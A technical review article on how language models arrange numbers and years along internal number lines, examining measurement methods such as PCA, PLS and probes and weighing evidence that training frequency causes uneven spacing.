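# How language models space numbers and years, and whether training frequency explains it

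## Numbers inside a language model, and the claim about their spacing

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works internally with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Where the text contains "47" or "1902", some of these vectors carry information about how large the number is or how late the year is. Researchers can extract this information and use it to place the values along a line. The values usually fall in their natural order, with 3 between 2 and 4, but the spacing is often uneven, with neighbouring values much closer together in some parts of the line than in others. One explanation is that values that occur often in the model's training text end up crowded together, while rare ones end up farther apart. Whether this is right depends partly on what counts as a number inside a model and on how researchers construct the line.

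### Tokens and hidden states

Before a model can process text, a separate program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits from a fixed list. Byte-pair encoding, a common method for building the list, tends to give frequent strings their own tokens, so a year may be one token or several. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, multiples of 100 and years of the twentieth century are single tokens, while rarer years such as 1732 are split into two, "17" and "32" (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*). Among newer models, OLMo2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "2002" into "200" and "2" (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*). Mistral-7B gives each digit its own token.

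How a tokenizer splits years can greatly affect a model's performance. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a test in which a sentence about a war is cut off after the first two digits of the year it ended, and the model has to complete the year plausibly. GPT-2 small scored 100%, while Llama-3-8B, a much larger model from Meta, scored 0%. Llama 3 splits years into three digits and then one, so it had presumably never seen one two-digit token followed by another. Tokenization also makes it harder to isolate the effect of training frequency, because comparing common with rare years in GPT-2 also means comparing one token with two, a difference that frequency creates before the model learns anything.

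The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector using the earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and in Llama-2-13B it has 5,120 components. When a number spans several tokens, researchers usually read the hidden state at the last one, because the model hasn't processed all the digits until then. The choice of layer also matters. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, found that the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B mostly reflected how many digits a number had, and that a close estimate of its value appeared only about ten layers in.

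### Drawing a line through hidden states

A projection takes a weighted sum of a hidden state's thousands of components, giving a single number that can be placed on a line. Three methods of choosing the weights are common in this literature.

A linear probe is a linear regression. The researcher supplies the true values, and the regression finds the weights that best predict them from the hidden states. Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the true values. It finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and if the values fall in order along that direction, they form a number line. Partial least squares (PLS) is between the two. It finds directions in the hidden states that vary together with the true values, and can combine several of them to make a prediction.

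Take the numbers 1 to 5 and suppose, purely for illustration, that each hidden state has two components instead of thousands.

| Value | Hidden state | Position by PCA | Position on first PLS direction | Prediction of linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 1.5) | 4.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | (7, 2) | 7.1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | (9, 1.5) | 9.1 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | (10, 0) | 10.0 | 10 | 5 |

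On the PCA line, the gaps between numbers shrink from about 4 to about 1 as the numbers get larger. The probe produces perfectly even steps from the same five hidden states by subtracting the second component from the first, multiplying by 0.4 and adding 1, which straightens the curve. PLS keeps the uneven gaps with one direction but reproduces the probe's even line with two. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that the value can be recovered from the hidden states, but poor evidence of how those states are spaced.

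The word "linear" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper causes some confusion. They gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained probes to read the numbers back from the hidden state. For numerical stability, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number. Zhu and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of the hidden state tracks this logarithm, which increases by the same amount from 20 to 40 as from 2,000 to 4,000. The title is therefore compatible with very uneven spacing between the numbers themselves.

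PCA can miss the quantity of interest, because the direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to it. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied facts such as people's birth years in Llama 2. Hidden states for people's names presumably differ in many respects besides birth year. Using regression on PCA directions, they found no small set that predicted the year, but seven PLS directions accounted for 91% of its variation. Once the numbers are placed along a line, a single figure can summarize how uneven their spacing is. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, use a scaling rate index, which is the factor by which successive gaps grow or shrink.

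### Written numbers, dates and recalled years

Studies of "numbers in language models" have looked at three different things.

The simplest case is a number written in the prompt. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) put 26 values between 1 and 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity", read the hidden state at the number, and averaged it over five sentences. AlQuabeh and colleagues showed the model three numbers, each followed by an equals sign and a copy of itself, then a fourth number followed only by an equals sign, and read the hidden state at that last equals sign.

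The same digits can represent a number or a year. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models every value from 1525 to 2524 twice, once after the label "Year:" and once after "Number:". In most of the models they examined, roughly 1% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) consistently responded more strongly to the "Year" version. The models' ratings of how similar two values were also followed different rules depending on whether the values were described as years or numbers. A result about the number 1874 therefore may not hold for the year 1874.

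The boundary between years and other numbers is not sharp, however. Van Adrichem and colleagues used prompts such as "In 1960 there", which OLMo2-7B continues with a past or a future verb depending on the year. They found a single direction in the hidden state that controls the tense. When they replaced the value along that direction with the value from another year, the verb changed to match. In early layers, this worked more than 90% of the time even when the replacement value came from a four-digit number that did not refer to a time, which suggests that these layers treat any number that looks like a year as one.

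The third object is a year that the prompt does not contain. Asked "In what year was Karl Popper born?", Llama 2 answers 1902, and the researcher has to find the year in the hidden state of a token that is not a number. Heinzerling and Inui read it at the last token of the person's name, and AlQuabeh and colleagues at the question mark, keeping only the people whose birth year the model got right. Something in that hidden state fairly clearly corresponds to the year, since Heinzerling and Inui could change the answer from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968 by shifting the hidden state along a "birthyear" direction. But the hidden state also has to hold other information about the person, and the line depends on which people are in the sample.

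Frequency also means different things for different objects. For a written number, it is how often the integer occurs in text, and for a date, it is how often the year occurs. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In [year]" in the two stages of OLMo2's pre-training data and found peaks at 2008 and 2010. For a recalled birth year, the relevant count might be how many people in the text were born that year, or how many times the text mentions their births. These counts may differ. The year 2008 appears often, for example, but few people born that year can have had biographies by the time the training data ended.

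### The human number line

The idea of an uneven number line comes from psychology. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two magnitudes is proportional to their size. Someone who needs at least 12 dots to notice a difference from 10 will need about 120 to notice a difference from 100. The constant of proportion, here 0.2, is called the Weber fraction.

Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale by assuming that every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. If each step multiplies the magnitude by 1 + k, where k is the Weber fraction, then the number of steps from a starting magnitude S₀ up to S is

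log(S / S₀) / log(1 + k).

With k = 0.2, going from 10 to 20 takes about 3.8 steps, and so does going from 100 to 200, while going from 100 to 110 takes only about half a step. On this scale, pairs of numbers with the same ratio are the same distance apart, and large numbers crowd together. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have argued that people represent numbers mentally on such a logarithmic line. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* treats the line as a metaphor for Weber's law, in which each quantity is a bell-shaped spread of activation that overlaps with its neighbours.

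Some of the evidence comes from asking people to mark where a number belongs on a blank line. Robert Siegler and John Opfer, among other psychologists, found that young children who place numbers between 0 and 100 give too much room to the small ones. *Fast or Slow?* describes a gradual shift towards even spacing between kindergarten and fourth grade. Dehaene and colleagues found something similar among the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with very few number words. Participants with little schooling placed numbers logarithmically, and those with more schooling placed Portuguese number words evenly. Researchers dispute whether the marks reflect an internal number line. *Money counts* points out that participants may be judging proportions instead, in which case the marks need not match one.

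AlQuabeh and colleagues took their hypothesis from this literature. The analogy with humans gives model-builders something to test, but it explains the spacing by size. In humans, small numbers are spaced farther apart because they are small. An explanation based on frequency is different, even where it predicts the same spacing.

### What the frequency claim asserts

The claim is that values common in a model's training text, such as recent birth years, are compressed on its number line, that rare values are expanded, and that the difference in frequency causes both. Each of these three parts needs its own kind of evidence.

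1. Spacing is uneven: the distance between neighbouring values changes along the line. A sound way of measuring distance is enough to establish this.
2. The unevenness follows frequency, with smaller gaps where values are more common. This requires counts from the training text, or a good stand-in for it, set against the gaps.
3. Frequency causes the unevenness, so that a model trained on the same material with altered frequencies would develop different gaps. Only an experiment that changes the frequencies, or something close to one, can show it.

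The first part has a fair amount of support. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the gaps between birth years shrink towards the present. The third part has much less support. Cacioli favours an explanation from training statistics, but describes his evidence as correlational because he did not manipulate the training distribution. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues say the same of their comparison of nine models in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*.

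Integers seem to show the opposite of what the second part of the claim predicts. Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers 1 to 1,000 in a large sample of web text, and on his fitted curve an integer ten times as large appears about one-sixth as often. In the models he tested, the distances between numbers were close to logarithmic, which puts 1 as far from 2 as 100 is from 200, so the small, frequent integers are spread farther apart. Calendar years also seem hard to reconcile with the claim, since larger models tend to distinguish years near the present best. Efficient coding, the theory researchers most often invoke here, doesn't support the claim either. It holds that a limited code should give more resolution to values that occur more often, and the derivation in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) implies spacing in proportion to frequency.

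Models may crowd larger integers together simply because they are larger, as people seem to, but numerical size can't explain marked crowding among recent birth years. On a logarithmic scale, a one-year step at 2000 is only a tenth shorter than one at 1800, which is far too small a difference. If the crowding of recent years is real, something other than numerical size must account for most of it, and frequency is one candidate.

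## What compression means and how spacing is measured

A stretch of a number line is compressed when neighbouring values lie closer together there than elsewhere on the same line, and expanded when they lie farther apart. The comparison only makes sense within one line because hidden states are much longer vectors in some layers and models than in others. A gap of 0.3 may be large in one model and tiny in another.

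Whether integers count as compressed also depends on the size of the step. On a logarithmic line, 100 is as far from 200 as 1 is from 2, but the distance from 100 to 101 is about one-seventieth of the distance from 100 to 200. Large integers are therefore compressed when measured in steps of one, but evenly spaced when measured in doublings. Researchers who call large integers compressed usually mean steps of one. Years cause less confusion because the obvious step is one year.

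Even with the step fixed, there are several ways to measure the distance between two values, and the same hidden states can look evenly spaced by one measure and very unevenly spaced by another.

### Distance between hidden states

The most direct way to measure spacing is in the full space, using every component of the hidden state. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between components. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, so it ignores their lengths. If every hidden state has length 1, the two measures rank all pairs identically, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance. Otherwise the rankings can differ, because two hidden states that point in the same direction but differ in length have zero cosine distance and a positive Euclidean distance.

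Full-space distance doesn't depend on a choice of direction, but it includes every difference between two hidden states, not only the difference in number or year. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, gives each digit its own token. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that its hidden states for years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, resemble each other. Some of the distance between two years in this model therefore depends on how the years are written.

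A second measure follows the curve that the hidden states trace as the value increases. Adding up the distances between successive neighbours gives the curve's length. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) proved that length along the curve is proportional to the distance between values, with the same constant everywhere, if the cosine similarity of the representations of nearby values depends smoothly on that distance and on nothing else. The researcher can choose any measure of distance between values, such as the number of years between two dates or the difference between their logarithms. If the curve's length grows in proportion to the number of years, the years are evenly spaced along it.

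Modell and colleagues also located the years 1900 to 1999 along a curve in GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of the hidden state that concerns twentieth-century years, linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured the shortest route through these links from the average point for 1900 to each other point. The order of these distances matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so the result is compatible with any spacing.

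The third measure is the gap between two values on a one-dimensional projection, which is what most plots of number lines show. If the step between their hidden states has length L and is at an angle θ to the projection line, the gap is L·cos θ. This equals L when the step is parallel to the line and zero when it is perpendicular. Two values can therefore be close together on a projection because their hidden states are similar, or because the step between them is mostly in another direction.

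The difference is visible in the five numbers used earlier to compare the three methods. Their hidden states ran along a slight arc from (0, 0) for the number 1 to (10, 0) for the number 5.

| Step | Length in the full space | Gap on the PCA line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 to 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The spacing is uneven by both measures. The first step is 2.4 times as long as the last in the full space and about 4.5 times as long on the PCA line. The ratio is larger on the line because the last step is mostly perpendicular to the line, which therefore captures little of that step's length.

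### Resolution

Resolution is how well one can tell neighbouring values apart. It depends on their spacing and on the noise, which is how much the position of a single value varies. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* derives that the number of distinguishable levels near a value is proportional to the slope of the line at that point divided by the noise.

Recent years can be compressed and still be easy to tell apart, provided that the noise in their positions is small enough. Suppose that two integers lie 1.0 apart on a line and that the position of each varies with a standard deviation of 1.0. Two years elsewhere on the line lie only 0.1 apart, but their positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the variation follows a bell curve, a classifier that puts the boundary halfway between each pair will confuse the integers about 31% of the time and the years about 0.6%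 of the time, even though the years are ten times closer together.

A language model computes essentially the same hidden state each time it processes the same prompt, so noise here means variation across contexts. The hidden state for "50" is different in a sentence about quantities and a sentence about prices, and whatever part of the model uses the number has to work with both. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) measured this variation as the spread of each number's hidden states across the five sentences of his Weber's law study. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread along the first principal component fell as the numbers grew, roughly in proportion to the number raised to the power −0.19.

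If spacing is logarithmic and the spread follows this exponent, making a number ten times as large shrinks the gap to the next integer to a tenth and the spread to about 65%. The ratio of gap to spread therefore falls to about 15% of its earlier value, rather than the 10% expected if the spread stayed constant. In this case, spacing accounts for most of the loss of resolution, but spacing alone overstates it.

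Cacioli also found that common numbers had the widest spread, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 between spread and frequency in web text. He suggests that common numbers appear in more varied contexts. If so, frequency could affect resolution by increasing the noise, even if it didn't affect the spacing. But the measurement is rough. It used only five fixed sentences, a small sample of the contexts in which a number can appear. The trend in the full space was also weak, and it almost disappeared when he subtracted the average shift that each sentence caused.

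The word "precision" can also mislead. In his paper on Weber's law, Cacioli defines local precision as one divided by the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring numbers. This figure rises as neighbours move closer together, but if the noise is constant, resolution falls.

### Two quantities called β

Researchers use two different numbers to summarise the shape of a line, and both go by the letter β.

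To calculate the scaling rate index, AlQuabeh and colleagues take the positions x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on along the line and look for the positive constants α and β that minimise

Σ [(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) − α·βⁱ]².

The constant α sets the overall scale, and β is the ratio of each gap to the one before. The PCA gaps in the five-number example give an index of about 0.66, and the full-space steps give about 0.73. After presenting this formula, the paper describes fitting α·βⁱ to the positions themselves instead of the gaps. Unlike the fit to the gaps, this does not measure spacing, because positions on a projection have no natural zero and the result would depend on where the line starts. For example, the positions 1 to 5 would give about 1.38 and 101 to 105 would give about 1.01, although both sets are evenly spaced.

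The meaning of an index depends on the values used to compute it. For integers, AlQuabeh and colleagues took groups of numbers around successive powers of ten and averaged the positions within each group. On a logarithmic line, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally far apart, so the index is 1. On a linear line, each gap is ten times the last, so the index is 10. An index of 2 therefore describes strong compression, even though it is above 1, with position growing roughly as the cube root of the number. An index below 1 means that the numbers are compressed even more than on a logarithmic line.

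If the groups have equal widths instead, such as successive spans of 50 years, linear spacing gives an index of 1. Any compression of the higher values lowers the index by an amount that depends on the range.

The Stevens exponent, named after the psychologist S. S. Stevens, describes the shape of the line directly. Cacioli takes the distance d between every pair of numbers a and b and fits

d = c + s·|a^β − b^β|,

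where c and s are constants and β is the exponent. With β = 1, distance grows in proportion to the difference between the numbers. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes logarithmic, because a^β is then close to 1 + β·ln a, and the constant s absorbs the factor β. Leaving c aside, the formula makes the distance from 100 to 200 exactly 100^β times the distance from 1 to 2. That is a hundred times for an exponent of 1, ten times for 0.5, and only about 5% more for 0.01.

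When the groups are centred on powers of ten, the scaling rate index equals 10 raised to the Stevens exponent. The table gives both for three exact line shapes, using four groups wherever the groups have equal widths.

| Shape of the line | Stevens exponent | Index, groups at powers of ten | Index, equal widths, 0 to 1,000 | Index, equal widths, 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
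| Square root | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic | near 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

A logarithmic line would thus give an index of 0.5 on groups of equal width for the integers up to 1,000, but for years the same index would mean far more compression than any logarithm could produce. The last column also shows why we can't tell from two centuries of dates whether a model places years linearly or logarithmically.

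Neither number is a complete description. A fit to four groups estimates two constants from only three gaps, so it almost always fits well. If the constant c in Stevens's formula is well above zero, any two different numbers are at least c apart, perhaps just because they are different tokens. The compression then applies only to the part of the distance above c, so 999 and 1,000 could be easy to tell apart even when the exponent is near zero.

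### Comparing whole tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis starts from a table of the distances between every pair of values (325 pairs for Cacioli's 26 numbers), so it doesn't need a line. The researcher then works out what the table would look like under a theory, using |a − b| for linear spacing or |log a − log b| for logarithmic spacing, for example, and calculates the rank correlation between the two tables. The theories order the pairs differently. For example, 5 and 10 are farther apart than 1 and 4 under linear spacing but closer together under logarithmic spacing.

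An ordinary significance test would make the correlation look far more significant than it is, because the 325 distances aren't independent. Each number appears in 25 of them, so one odd hidden state affects 25 entries. The usual remedy is a permutation test called the Mantel test. It shuffles the labels of the numbers, so that the hidden state for 7 might now count as the one for 300, then rebuilds the table with its rows and columns in the new order and recalculates the correlation. Cacioli did this 10,000 times for each comparison. If hardly any of the shuffled tables match the theory as well as the real one does, the match is unlikely to be chance.

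The test rules out the possibility that distance is unrelated to the size of the numbers. It cannot distinguish linear from logarithmic spacing, since both tables may pass easily. To decide between them, Cacioli compared the correlations themselves, along with a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

Rank correlations are also limited because they depend only on the order of the pairs. Squaring every distance in a table, or taking every square root, leaves the correlation unchanged. Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression of large numbers would produce similar results to a logarithm. The method provides good evidence that large numbers are compressed, but weaker evidence for a particular formula.

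### How a projection can create unevenness

Projecting a curve onto a line can produce compression even when the hidden states are perfectly evenly spaced. Karkada and colleagues provide a formula that shows by how much. They consider vectors for years whose similarity depends only on how many years apart they are, as might happen if nearby years tend to appear in the same passages. If similarity falls off exponentially with the gap, the first principal component is proportional to sin(kx). Here x runs from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and k satisfies

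k = π − arctan(σk),

where σ sets how slowly the similarity fades.

In this model, consecutive years are all exactly the same distance apart in the full space. For the years 1700 to 2020, x is (year − 1860)/160. Taking σ = 1 as an illustration gives k ≈ 2.03. The figures below are calculated from the formula with that value and do not appear in the paper.

| Year | Position on the first component | Spacing compared with 1860 |
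|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 1900 | 0.49 | 87% |
| 1940 | 0.85 | 53% |
| 1980 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 44%, in reverse |

Neighbouring years around 1940 are about half as far apart on this line as those around 1860. The years reverse direction along the line near 1984, so 2020 has almost the same position as 1948. Anyone who saw only this projection would conclude that the model places recent years closer together than earlier ones.

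This happens because the curve keeps bending into new directions. Two years a century apart are a hundred steps apart along the curve, but in the full space they are only about nine times as far apart as adjacent years. No single direction can follow such a curve from end to end. The first component follows the middle of the range well but not the ends, where the curve has turned mostly into other components. A different σ would change the figures but not the pattern. For any σ, k lies between π/2 and π, which puts one turning point in the first quarter of the range and another in the last.

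In this example, the early years are as compressed as the late ones, and the spacing at 1780 is the same as at 1940. If frequency caused the compression, only the end with the more common years would be crowded. Compression at both ends of a plot is therefore a reason to suspect that the projection produced it.

Real data seem to contain curves of this kind. Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on Wikipedia and found that the components for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted waves. They also found kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the many articles about those events. A smooth bend over three centuries can't cause a kink a few years wide, so local irregularities like these more likely reflect something about the years themselves.

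The problem extends beyond years. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", wave patterns that PCA can produce from data that don't oscillate, because the data change smoothly over time or space. Using two components instead of one does not always help. Modell and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months look like circles on the first two components but also move up and down along a third.

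### How fitting the target distorts spacing

PLS has a different problem, because it uses the true values to choose its directions. To find the first direction, it multiplies each hidden state by its true value minus the average, then adds up the results. Values far from the average therefore have the most influence on this direction.

This has a large effect when the numbers are powers of ten. The average of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 is about 2,800. The three smaller numbers are roughly 1,800 to 2,800 below it, and the largest is more than 7,000 above. PLS therefore finds a direction that mostly separates 10,000 from the other three, and the resulting line tends to place 10,000 far from the smaller numbers, which are close together. A linear scale has this same pattern, so the scaling rate index rises whatever the original spacing was.

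The results of AlQuabeh and colleagues fit this account. In all six models they tested on integers, PLS gave a higher index than PCA, for example 2.62 compared with 0.83 in LLaMA-2-7B and 14.87 compared with 1.05 in Mistral-7B. They conclude that PLS distorts the spacing and that PCA preserves it. Their claim about PLS is well supported, although they usually applied the two methods to different layers, which may account for some of the difference. Their claim about PCA is too strong, since PCA can also create compression when the points lie on a curve.

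When a linear probe fits perfectly, its output reproduces the spacing of the target that the researcher chose, as in the five-number example. A perfect fit is easy to achieve when there are few values. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights for 26 numbers and fitted them exactly at every layer. With so many weights, a regression can generally place 26 numbers at any 26 positions, including random ones.

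### How the sample distorts spacing

Both methods also depend on which values the sample contains and how often each appears. Suppose the hidden states for seven values are spaced evenly around a semicircle with a radius of 1. If the sample contains each value once, the PCA line runs parallel to the diameter, and the gaps at the two ends are both 0.13. If the sample instead contains the last three values eight times each and the other four once, the hidden states stay the same, but the PCA line tilts by about 19 degrees. The last gap more than doubles, to 0.29, and the first two values swap order along the line. The first PLS direction tilts by about 17 degrees, with similar effects on the spacing and order.

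Oversampling the later values expanded them in this example. It could have a different effect on a curve of another shape, so there is no simple correction. The risk is greatest when researchers can't choose how the values are distributed. They can pick integers that cover a range evenly, but a list of famous people contains far more births in some decades than in others. Keeping only the people whose birth years the model gets right may make the sample even more uneven.

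The sample can make a line look compressed even when its spacing is perfectly even. Suppose a researcher divides the sample into four groups with the same number of items in each, and the items become denser towards the upper end. The groups might be centred on 100, 180, 220 and 240. On an even line, the gaps between these centres are 80, 40 and 20, which gives an index of 0.5. The way researchers group birth years can therefore affect how much compression they measure.

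### Checks for a claim about spacing

Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix. A claim that part of a model's number line is compressed is more credible if it passes the following checks.

1. The values fall in order. In Llama-3.1-8B, the PCA line of AlQuabeh and colleagues for integers had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the true order. Its index of 1.14 looks close to logarithmic but says little about a line on which the numbers are this badly mixed up.
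2. Neighbouring values are also closer together in the full space, by both Euclidean and cosine distance.
3. The compression stays with the same values when the range changes. In the example based on the formula of Karkada and colleagues, the spacing at 1980 is 5% of that in the middle of the range. If the sample covers only 1900 to 2020 and similarity fades at the same rate per year, the figure rises to 83%. Real compression around 1980 would not vanish because someone left out the eighteenth century.
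4. It survives a balanced sample, with the same number of items from each decade or each span of integers.
5. The index differs from what a known line would give. Running an artificial linear line and an artificial logarithmic one through the same groups and the same fit shows what β means for that particular study.
6. Tokenisation doesn't explain it. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated their analysis with random strings of letters that matched the lengths of the tokenised numbers, and Cacioli checked whether his result held for numbers that are single tokens. PCA can easily pick up such differences. When Karkada and colleagues studied the names of US states in Gemma 2 2B, the first component mainly separated names of two tokens, such as New York, from the rest, and they left it out.
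7. It appears in more than one layer. AlQuabeh and colleagues report the layer where the line explains the most variance, and themselves advise caution about this choice. Cacioli tested all 16 layers in the second half of each of his two main models.
8. If the claim is about resolution, it includes a measurement of noise, taken along the same line and over a reasonable variety of contexts.

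## Whole numbers: the evidence for and against logarithmic spacing

Two studies have measured the spacing of integers directly, and both found it much closer to logarithmic than to linear. Other researchers, working with some of the same models, instead describe hidden states as representing a number by its separate digits, by a set of waves, or by a mixture of its size and spelling. If any one of these descriptions were complete, 100 and 101 would be about as far apart as 1 and 2, and there would be no compression of large integers to explain.

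### Groups of numbers around powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues drew random numbers from 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on, with each later group around a power of ten. They kept a number only if the model copied it correctly after the final equals sign. For groups like these, a scaling rate index of 1 means logarithmic spacing and 10 means linear spacing.

In the table, "order" is the rank correlation between a number's position on the line and its true place in the sequence. For the random letter strings used as a control, the sequence runs roughly from short to long.

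| Model | Order, PCA | Index, PCA | Index, PLS | Order of letter strings, PCA | Index of letter strings, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

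Every PCA index is far below 10, the value for linear spacing, so the paper is misleading when it describes the models with higher indices as approaching linear spacing. An index of 1.33 corresponds to a Stevens exponent of about 0.12, which means that position grows roughly as the eighth root of the number. At the low end, Pythia's index of 0.54 means that its spacing is more compressed than a logarithm, with each tenfold increase covering only about half the distance of the one before.

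The PLS results also favour compression. Despite the method's bias towards linear spacing, the index is below 5 in five of the six models. The sixth, Mistral, has an index of 14.87, but the standard deviation across runs was more than 8, so this value is too imprecise to interpret.

The rank correlations in the order column can be high even when a model puts nearby numbers in the wrong order. If a model put four equally large groups of numbers in the right order but shuffled the numbers randomly within each group, its rank correlation would still be about 0.94. Five of the six models score between 0.93 and 0.97, so these figures don't show that any of them places 95 before 96, or even 85 before 115.

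Hidden states that encoded only the number of digits would pass the whole test and look like an almost perfect logarithmic number line. The numbers from 1 to 20 have 1.55 digits on average, and the next three groups have about 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. These averages rise in almost equal steps, so the index would be about 1.0, and with four groups the rank correlation would be about 0.97. This possibility is a real concern for LLaMA-2-7B because the reported figures come from layer 3, well before the layers in which Zhu and colleagues could estimate values closely.

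The random letter strings were meant to address this problem but only partly do. They have no numerical size, so any line they form must reflect something else, most likely length. In Pythia, the strings are nearly as well ordered as the numbers and compressed by almost the same amount (0.53 against 0.54). In Mistral, they are also well ordered, and they are more compressed than the numbers. In the other four models, the strings are poorly ordered, which makes their index hard to interpret. Unusually, Llama-3.1-8B orders the letter strings better than the numbers.

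AlQuabeh and colleagues put more weight on another difference, which is that the first principal component accounts for 31% to 60% of the variation among the numbers but only 16% to 24% among the letter strings. This suggests that numbers line up along one direction more than arbitrary strings do. It doesn't show that numerical size determines the spacing along that direction, and for Pythia in particular there is little reason to think it does.

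### Distances between pairs of numbers

Cacioli compared the distances between all pairs of his 26 numbers, without projecting them onto a line. He registered his hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data. In both main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at all 16 late layers, with both cosine and Euclidean distance.

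Logarithmic spacing fit much better than linear spacing. At the best layers of Llama, the difference between two numbers' logarithms accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while the plain difference between the numbers accounted for 14% to 32%. The rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. The original Llama-3-8B, before Meta trained it to follow instructions, gave similar figures (88% and 0.95), so the spacing already develops during pretraining, when the model learns from ordinary text.

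The Stevens exponent was about 0.01 in both models, which makes the spacing nearly logarithmic. It was also 0.01 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that Cacioli added later, even though the fit was much weaker. The estimates may be identical because the fitting procedure stopped at its lower limit. If so, the true spacing could be more compressed than a logarithm, as the PCA indices below 1 in three of the older models suggest.

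In Qwen, logarithmic spacing accounted for at most 54% of the variation in distance, with a rank correlation of up to 0.79, excluding the final layer, whose higher figures Cacioli regards as a probable artefact. He suggests that the fit might be weaker because Qwen's hidden states are shorter, but they are only about an eighth shorter, so this explanation isn't very convincing. Linear spacing still did worse at every layer.

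Cacioli's controls for length are stronger than the letter strings. He found that crossing a digit boundary changed the distance by more than 0.8 standard deviations at most layers. But when he separated the effects of magnitude and digit count, the logarithm uniquely explained 55% to 63% of the variation and the number of digits 8% to 15%. Tokenisation made little difference. Llama has a single token for 25 of the 26 numbers, and the single-token check changed the fit by only 0.006. Mistral splits every number into digits, but its results also favour logarithmic spacing. Length alone therefore can't explain Cacioli's results.

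The main weakness is the choice of numbers. The list includes every integer from 1 to 10, then 15, 20, 30, 40 and so on up to 100, followed by 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Above 10, the numbers are at least five apart, and usually much more, so the claim that consecutive integers are compressed at large values is an extrapolation.

The last digit also barely varies in the list, since 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in zero. If the hidden state contains separate information about the last digit, it can barely affect the distances among these numbers, however strong it is. A study that used numbers such as 137, 482 and 913 might have found a noticeably worse fit.

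Cacioli also tested durations from one second to one year and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, and logarithmic spacing again fit better than linear spacing. But in a further check, expressions for the same quantity in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less similar to each other than expressions for different quantities in the same unit, so wording can matter more than size, at least for these expressions.

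### Linear values

The other descriptions of number representations are based on what a probe can recover. The earliest, a linear account from Zhu and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It relied on probes that predicted each number's logarithm. The correlations were very high at every layer, but even at the best layer, the probes came within 1% of the right number less than half the time.

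The two findings are compatible because the numbers span a wide range. They had two to ten digits, which covers about 30 doublings, and an error of 1% is only about one seventieth of a doubling. A probe could explain 99.9% of the variation on this logarithmic scale and still typically be off by about 20%. High correlations therefore show that the hidden states contain a number's rough size, but not that they contain its exact value in this form.

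Zhu and colleagues also tried small neural networks as probes, which can fit curves that a linear regression can't. These did no better, which suggests that a weighted sum is enough to read the value, but the result doesn't show how the values are spaced.

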